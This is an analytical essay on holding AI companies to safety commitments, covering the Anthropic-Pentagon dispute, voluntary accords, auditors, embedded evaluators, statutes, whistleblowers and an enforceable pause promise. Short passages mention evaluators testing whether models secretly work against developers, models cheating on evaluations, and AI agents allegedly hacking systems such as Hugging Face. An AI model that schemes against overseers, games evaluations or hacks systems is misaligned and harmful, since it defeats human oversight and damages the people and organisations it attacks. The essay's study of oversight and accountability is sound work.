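The government's best argument against Anthropic is that a supplier that can withhold or restrict a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says that decisions about war must stay with officials who are accountable to the president and the public. The government's lawyer warned the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). An officer cannot safely plan an operation around software if its maker might object to the next operation.

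Philip Pettit's theory of freedom supports part of this argument. Nobody elected Amodei, and citizens can't remove him if they dislike his judgement. Someone who admires his two limits might be appalled if another chief executive used the same power to refuse to help defend an ally.

The argument justifies the Pentagon in buying from another company, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but not a boycott of Anthropic by firms whose business has nothing to do with defence. Hegseth is also not the only official accountable to voters. Congress could write the two limits into law, or reject them, after a public debate.

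"All lawful uses" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. The department's own lawyers would usually decide first, and the public might never learn what they decided. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If that is true, Anthropic's limits would have restricted little that the Pentagon wanted to do, and the dispute was mainly about who would interpret them in doubtful cases. Michael says Anthropic's leaders suggested in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception, which a general could reasonably refuse to do in the middle of a battle.

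### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Under the excerpts it published, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but may not use them to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased personal data.

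The weapons clause mostly repeats limits that already bind the Pentagon. Because the clause refers to department policy, the Pentagon could loosen part of the limit by changing that policy, without asking OpenAI. The surveillance clause is stronger because it covers data that an agency might otherwise buy legally. But it applies only to intentional surveillance, so a program that gathers Americans' data while pursuing foreigners might not violate it.

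OpenAI argued that its practical safeguards mattered more than the contract's wording. It planned to run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems and involve its own security-cleared staff. Those measures could well catch misuse that a contract alone would not. But under the D.C. Circuit's later reasoning, a safety system that refuses a lawful military request might count as a supply chain risk. OpenAI may therefore be able to keep its safeguards only as long as the Pentagon accepts them.

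The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes a leaked memo in which Amodei told his staff that the safety arrangements were "safety theater". He had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. OpenAI could reply that it got some limits into a working contract, while Anthropic now has no say in how the military uses AI.

### What held Anthropic's limits in place

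Under the existing contract, Anthropic could refuse new terms but could not make the Pentagon stay. Anthropic also could not have enforced the limits by itself. The district court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" because the company cannot see how the military uses its models.

Conviction probably explains the refusal best. Anthropic knew about the threatened boycott three days before the deadline, and no court or regulator would have punished it for giving in. In the earlier model of when people break rules, yielding was worth billions and carried a small expected penalty, so only a strong unwillingness to yield could keep the limits in place. Amodei may also have expected the courts to block the worst of the punishment, which would have made refusing less risky than it looked.

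Yet on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic's new safety framework took effect without the old promise to pause. The same leaders dropped one rule and risked billions for another in the same week, so their character alone can't explain the difference. A long pause would have threatened Anthropic's whole business, while the Pentagon was threatening part of it. Publicity may also have mattered, since customers would have been much more likely to notice a surrender to Hegseth than a quiet change to the framework.

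That publicity also gave Anthropic a reputational reason to refuse, because it presents itself to customers and potential employees as the careful AI company. Its employees might have left if it had yielded, though nothing in the court's account shows that they forced the decision. OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

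The courts ruled after Anthropic had refused. Their rulings affected the consequences of refusing, but no court ordered the Pentagon to respect the limits. Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March stopped the government from enforcing the measures challenged in her court, including the wider boycott. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation during what it called an active military conflict. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

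Anthropic also had a model the government wanted. In April it announced Mythos, which had unusual cyber abilities, and was soon discussing it with White House officials. According to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun to use it. A smaller company with an ordinary product might have gone bankrupt before its case reached a judge.

### Google's deleted pledge

Google had a similar limit and removed it without a public ultimatum. In 2018 about 4,000 of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles with a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it removed the list from the principles.

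Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the new principles in a blog post. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but does not rule out any particular use.

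Some employees objected on internal message boards. Parul Koul, the president of a union of Google workers, criticised the company for dropping the commitment without consulting its staff or the public. Nothing on the scale of the 2018 revolt followed. Google had dismissed about 50 people the year before over protests against a contract with the Israeli government, so its workers knew they could be fired for protesting.

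Google's staff had been the pledge's main enforcers, but they had lost much of their power by the time Google wanted to change it. Google could also change the pledge without anyone's consent, because it was the company's own policy. Its leaders may have sincerely changed their minds about defence work after Russia invaded Ukraine, as many people in the technology industry did. But the 2018 principles already allowed Google to work with the military on cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. A belief that democracies need help with defence might justify dropping the ban on weapons, but it doesn't explain why Google also dropped its promise about surveillance.

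### A president as the guardrail

In mid-September 2026 Trump rejected calls for guardrails on AI, saying the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He was arguing that a leader's personal qualities can replace rules entirely, but strength and intelligence are not the same as good character. They could make a president more effective at using AI to spy on opponents.

A president has one advantage over a company's founder, which is that voters can replace him. But they can do so only every four years, and the next president may be neither strong nor smart. The claim also leaves out pressure by the president. Richard Nixon pressed the chairman of the Federal Reserve for lower interest rates before an election, and a president could similarly press an AI company to release a useful model early, with nobody able to stop him if he is the only guardrail.

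### An accord without an enforcer

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

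The one-page document commits each company to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length.

| Layer | What the company must do | What the accord leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems | How dangerous is too dangerous |
| Internal checking team | Make sure the controls work and problems get fixed | Whether managers can overrule or dismiss the team |
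| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess the controls | Who chooses the auditor, and what tests it uses |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed | What happens if it does not |

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it is not legally binding, so no one can take a company to court for breaking it. A signatory that ignores it risks only embarrassment, and only if people find out. They may not, because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and nothing in the published terms requires the committee to tell the government or the public what it learns. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no common auditor and sets no standard method of testing.

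In the earlier model's terms, an auditor raises the chance of detecting a breach, but the accord adds almost no penalty for one. The auditor resembles Pennsylvania's council of censors, which could inspect but not enforce, except that the council published its findings.

The accord is still better than nothing. An engineer who finds that a safeguard has failed can now point to a promise that their chief executive signed in front of the president. If a company falsely claims in public to follow the accord, a state official might sue it for deception, as California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over other promises. The text also says that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps", so the accord could serve as a first draft of a law.

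So far the follow-up has mainly been new terminology and appointments. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows it, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. He said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton could persuade companies to take the accord seriously, but he is not an outside enforcer, because the accord gives him no power to punish a company that doesn't and he works for a president who has promised never to "stifle" AI.

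### Delay and campaign money in public law

Politicians can weaken a law without changing what it requires by postponing when it takes effect. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight on "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Many of these duties were to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

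The delay was defensible because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and some countries had not appointed regulators. A hospital supplier, for example, would have faced penalties without a settled way to show that its product was legal. The law that introduced the delay also tightened some rules, banning AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

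Critics can answer that companies had known the original date since 2024 and that many lobbied for the delay. People who lose a job or a loan because of a faulty system will have less protection for another 16 months. If late standards always lead to a later deadline, companies that help write the standards have little reason to hurry. The delay matters less for the most capable AI models, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models follow a separate timetable that began in August 2025.

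In the United States, AI companies and investors also try to influence who writes the law. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one national standard instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. By February 2026, Meta had committed $65 million to its own political committees. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

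These figures date from before most of the campaign for the November midterms, so the final totals are probably much higher. Even so, the sums are tiny compared with what the companies could gain. Anthropic earned $20 million about every four hours, on average, in the first nine months of 2026. The spending may also influence legislators it doesn't target. When a committee spends heavily against one sponsor of an AI bill, every other legislator can see that the same might happen to them if they sponsor the next one.

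Anthropic's donation deserves the same suspicion as the others. It supports regulation, which fits the company's stated values, but strict safety rules could also burden smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply. A donor's motives are nearly impossible to check from outside, so a voter would have to look at the particular rules each group supports.

### Telling correction from surrender

Rules can be bad, and bad ones should be changed. A company might find that a test flags harmless models, or a legislature that a duty written for one technology makes no sense for another. Officials will also be slower to adopt rules they can never relax.

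A useful test of a rule change is whether the people making it would still want it if the pressure on them disappeared. Outsiders can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the stated reason is a fault in the rule or the burden of keeping it, and whether the change goes further than that reason requires.

| Change | Stated reason | Is it a fault in the rule? | Does the change fit the reason? |
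| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU delays high-risk duties | Standards and regulators were not ready | Yes, at least for a time | Mostly: the dates moved but the duties remain |
| Google deletes its list of banned uses | Democracies should lead a global competition | No, mainly a cost of keeping it | No: it also drops the surveillance promise |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Pausing alone lets careless rivals set the pace | Partly: the promise ignored what rivals would do | Partly: it would still pause with a significant lead |

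The direction in which a company changes its rules over time is also informative. If the rules were as likely to be too loose as too strict, honest corrections would tighten them about half the time, and the chance that six independent corrections in a row would all loosen them would be 1 in 64. Such a run could be innocent if the company began with unusually strict rules, but the company should be able to say which early rules were too strict and how it found out.

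A change that fails the test may still be right, and Anthropic's may have been. But whoever relaxes a rule because of circumstances should restore it when those circumstances change, and can say in advance what would bring it back. The EU set dates, and Anthropic says it would slow down if the whole industry did, a condition outsiders can at least watch for. Google's announcement gave neither a date nor a condition.

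## Outside checks, and rules about who may hold the job

To judge a company's reasons for relaxing a rule, an outsider needs to know what happened inside the company. The usual solution is an independent auditor. But the company normally chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The rules had sensible safeguards, since no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator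 could strip dishonest auditors of their certificates. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was less than it cost to take the readings properly, and some auditors evidently didn't take them.

The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

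| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, while repeat readings found that 59% did. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants where it had nothing to gain by lying, so the new system did not work by finding more honest auditors.

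Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. In the earlier model of when people break rules, honest audits raised the chance of detection (p) for everyone, but the loss if caught (L) was large only for the worst offenders.

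Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The average fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

Audits on these terms make it hard to leave a rule quietly unenforced, and they stop a company from replacing an auditor it dislikes. They don't prevent the government from amending the limit or ignoring the reports. Gujarat's industries had asked a court to scrap the audits because the regulator did not follow up on them.

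### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The first of its three steps was for each leading company to give a team of outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished products (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic committed to this step alone, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would adopt it too (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

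Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication (The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said the Reuters report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of evaluators' reports.

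On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR this access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can redact information in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms are considerably better than those of METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI's lawyers had to approve the published account.

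Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews its work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing this kind of tie. Accenture's position is closest to that of an auditor under Gujarat's old system.

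OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the information, Apollo can say so.

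Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx made the same complaint to NPR, saying that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read staff's internal messages about their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

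| | Gujarat's new system | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the evaluator | A random draw | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Nothing, once the auditor files it | Narrow categories, open to public dispute | Confidential evidence, and staff remarks it won't confirm |
| Who repeats the work | Engineering colleges, for a fifth of readings | Nobody, under the announced terms | Nobody, under the announced terms |
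| Who can act on a bad report | The state regulator | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Apollo itself warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. An embedded evaluator can make it harder for a company to ignore a rule in secret, and one who publishes can expose a strained interpretation of the rule. But the company can still amend the rule, and it can choose a friendlier evaluator when the agreement ends.

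Anthropic has compared its plan to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). But bank examiners work for the government, and the bank can't dismiss them. Dave Karpf objects to the industry policing itself at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that the man proposing the plan ran the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

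A regulator that copied Gujarat's system would charge AI companies a levy, draw evaluators by lot from a qualified list, and send a second team to repeat some of their tests. This would be harder than it was for factories because few groups can do the work, and METR is already part of both companies' programmes. The results would also be harder to check. A pollution reading can be compared with a second reading, but METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. One solution comes from a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could give evaluators a model with a planted flaw and pay more to those who find it.

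### What the statutes add

Amodei has called for outside testing to be mandatory rather than voluntary, and for a government agency that can block or withdraw a dangerous model, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does with aircraft (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). The FAA's record on the 737 MAX makes it an awkward precedent. Existing laws on the most capable models are much weaker than what he proposes.

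| Law | What it does | Applies from | Enforcer | Largest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect some whistleblowers | January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents | January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
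| Article 101 of the EU's AI Act | Sets fines for makers of general-purpose models that break the Act's duties or refuse regulators information or access | August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both state laws put their main duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. Anthropic backed both laws and SB 315, an Illinois transparency bill.

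Two other California bills, neither of which passed in 2025, concern the people who check AI developers. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over harm. If developers could choose the most lenient certifier, this would have recreated the old market in Gujarat. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to join a public register and given people a way to report an auditor's misconduct.

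SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable from outside the company. A company that secretly breaks its framework now breaks the law, and a court can reject a convenient reading of the framework. But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The fines are small compared with Anthropic's revenue. The company took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $5 million an hour, so SB 53's maximum fine for one violation equaled about 12 minutes of revenue. Article 101 allows much larger fines, but it bases the limit on the previous year's turnover, which lags behind a fast-growing company's current revenue. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, so its largest possible fine in 2026 would be $138 million, or about 27 hours of current revenue. In 2027 the limit would be at least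 $1 billion.

An enforcer also has to know what happened. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation of the summer's hacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 known incidents (CBS News), and he alleges in his complaint that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been open about them (Associated Press). OpenAI disputes the case. If Bonta is right, the state learned much of what it knows after the damage was done. Article 101 at least lets the Commission fine a company for withholding information, whether or not what it withheld turns out to be serious.

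Statutes also depend on politicians, who can delay or repeal them. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. For now, the law mostly requires developers to disclose what precautions they are willing to take.

### Employees who report and employees who vote

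Employees usually know about a breach before any evaluator or official does. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to investigate, but the law does not list journalists or outside evaluators.

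That gap may matter. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account (Formosa Deportiva, *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Whoever is right, an evaluator with access to the whole building will learn little if employees think they could be fired for talking.

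Protection from dismissal may also not be enough. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, pushed out or moved to lesser duties. Employees exposed 41% of the alleged frauds in healthcare, where the law often gives them a share of money recovered for the government, compared with 14% in other industries. Other differences between healthcare and those industries may explain part of this gap, but it is large.

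A whistleblower reward for AI employees would have to be very large. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers up to 30% of the penalties it collects, but 30% of SB 53's largest fine is only $300,000. NPR's estimate of the value of Anthropic employees' shares works out at almost $44 million per employee, so even a small fall in the share price could cost a whistleblower more than the reward.

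Seats on the board would give employees a say before a decision as well as a way to complain afterwards. In 2018, US Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed that employees of very large companies elect at least 40% of directors. In Germany, employees already fill half the supervisory board seats at companies with more than 2,000 workers, although shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. A chief executive would struggle to dismiss a director elected by secret ballot, which helps protect the people who enforce a rule.

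Volkswagen had workers' representatives on its board when it fitted millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Outside researchers and American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015. The workers' representatives may not have known about it, but they also had jobs to protect. At an AI company, employees with shares would have a similar reason to approve an early launch, as OpenAI's employees showed when most of them demanded Altman's return. Employees without shares, or a director elected only by the safety staff, might be more willing to vote for a delay.

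### Approving the person

Banking regulators go further and decide who may run a bank. After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame because nobody could show who was responsible for what. Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016. Regulators must approve anyone who takes a top job at a bank, and they consider the person's honesty, competence and financial soundness. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that person's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Banks must also certify every year that less senior staff in risky jobs are still fit to do them.

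This kind of test has a mixed record as a screen. In 2010, under an earlier version, regulators approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank. The bank nearly collapsed three years later. In 2018, under the new regime, regulators fined Jes Staley, who ran Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but let him stay. In 2023, two years after he left the bank, they banned him from senior jobs for approving a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

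Past misconduct helps predict future misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used the public register of American financial advisers and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct, and that they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. Yet 44% of those who lost their jobs over misconduct found another in the industry within a year. A register helps only if employers care about what it contains, and a first-time chief executive of an AI company will have no entry in it.

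The evidence that the regime deters misconduct is also thin. When the Bank of England's regulatory arm reviewed the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said behaviour had improved as a result. But firms have good reason to tell their regulator that its rules work, and no group of British banks was exempt from the rules to serve as a comparison. Personal fines are rare. The written statement of responsibilities may have the clearest effect, because a manager who has signed for a particular risk can't later say it was someone else's.

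An equivalent for AI would need to name one person accountable for each training run and one for each release. It would also need a regulator with enough technical knowledge to judge whether those people took reasonable steps, and penalties that still apply if they move to another company. It could also require approval for any new chief executive, which would make it harder to weaken a rule by replacing the people who enforce it.

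A character test would also create a new danger, because a government with the power to declare executives unfit could have removed Anthropic's chief executive instead of calling the company a supply chain risk. The regulator that interprets the test would therefore need at least as much independence from politicians as the executive does. Its members would need fixed terms, and it would need published criteria and a court to hear appeals.

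### What control costs

Every arrangement so far rests on the assumption that more checking improves conduct. The economist Bruno Frey warned that rules written for knaves can crowd out good motives, and some experimental evidence supports him. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. Some parents kept teachers waiting by collecting their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge 10 shekels (less than $3) for each child whose parent was more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing.

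Lateness roughly doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed at that level after they dropped the fine in the seventeenth week. There was no such change at the four other centres. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt bad about imposing on a teacher, but stopped feeling that way once lateness had a price, and that removing the price did not bring the feeling back.

The study covered only ten centres, and the fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. A fine of 500 shekels would surely have made parents come on time. The result shows the danger of a penalty that is too low to deter anyone but official enough to make breaking the rule seem like a purchase. A fine that an AI company can earn back in 12 minutes fits that description.

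Falk and Kosfeld (2006) studied distrust instead of price in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. They paired students in Zurich. One student, the agent, received 120 points and could give any number of them to the other, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could either require a minimum or leave the choice to the agent.

| Minimum available to the principal | Average gift when left free | Average gift when the principal insisted |
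| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 25 | 12 |
| 10 points | 23 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 27 | 25 |

Principals who insisted on a low minimum secured a few points but lost many more. A minimum of 20 did little harm, because it forced the selfish agents to give enough to make up for what the others held back. When the experimenters imposed a minimum, it did not reveal the principal's distrust, and agents were more generous than when the principal had chosen it. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner later repeated the experiment and again found that control led some agents to give less, but usually not by enough to leave the principal worse off.

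The economist Samuel Bowles reviewed this research in *The Moral Economy: Why Good Incentives Are No Substitute for Good Citizens* (2016). He concludes that lawmakers can't treat people's values as fixed while they adjust penalties, because people infer from a penalty how others see them and what kind of situation they are in. But he doesn't recommend doing without incentives. One of his examples is Ireland's small tax on plastic bags, which cut their use by more than 90% after 2002. The government had publicly explained the tax as a way to stop litter, so shoppers could see it as support for something they already thought was right.

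Penalties are therefore most likely to weaken good motives when they are small enough to look like a price, or when the person imposing them shows distrust of someone who was already behaving well. They can support good motives when a neutral body applies them to everybody and gives a moral reason that people accept. A penalty can also reassure careful people that careless ones won't profit. An AI company that wants to finish its tests can do so more easily if its rivals face a large fine for skipping theirs.

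### A promise to pause, rewritten

Suppose an AI company promises to pause training "if our safeguards fall behind our models' capabilities". The company can rewrite the promise at any time, decide for itself what "behind" means, keep training in secret, or put someone in charge who doesn't care about keeping it. The table shows a made-up replacement meant to prevent each of these.

| Route | Rewritten term | Whom it still depends on |
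| --- | --- | --- |
| Amendment | The promise is a contract with the state attorney general. Loosening it needs the attorney general's consent and takes effect a year later, and never for a model already in training. | An attorney general who resists donors, and legislators who don't cancel the contract |
| Reinterpretation | Training stops when an outside evaluator finds that a model can do anything on a published list of dangerous tasks. It resumes when the evaluator certifies that named safeguards have passed. An unclear result counts as a failure. | Evaluators who notice when a test measures the wrong thing |
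| Non-enforcement | Data centres report the company's computing use every month. A second team repeats a fifth of the tests without warning. Each day of forbidden training costs $50 million. | Engineers who report a hidden training run, and suppliers willing to upset a large customer |
| Replacement | A regulator draws evaluators by lot for a single three-year term and pays them from a levy. A new chief executive is bound by the same contract. | Whoever decides which evaluators qualify for the draw |

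The expected fine has to exceed what the company would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose a forbidden run of 60 days would earn the company $2 billion, the fine is $50 million a day, and the chance of detection is 80%. The expected fine is then 0.8 × 60 × $50 million, or $2.4 billion, which is more than the company would earn. If the fine were a single $1 million, the expected loss would be only $800,000, and the public would be relying almost entirely on the executives' reluctance to break the rule.

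These terms would bind the company even when it had a good reason to continue. A careless rival might be three weeks from finishing a more dangerous model, which is the case Anthropic worried about when it dropped its own promise. The contract could allow an exception if the evaluator and the attorney general both agreed and published their reasons. The chief executive would then have to persuade two people who gain nothing from the launch. They could still be wrong, and they would have to decide quickly, relying on the company for much of their information.

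A president could also order the company to keep going, as Hegseth threatened to do by invoking the Defense Production Act. A valid federal order would probably override a contract with a state. The chief executive would then be responsible for challenging the order in court, and the engineers would have to decide whether to carry it out while the case was pending.

The list of dangerous tasks will also be incomplete. If a model in training starts to do something alarming that isn't on the list, no term of the contract requires a pause. The first people to know will probably be the few engineers watching the run, and the contract can't force them to alert anyone.
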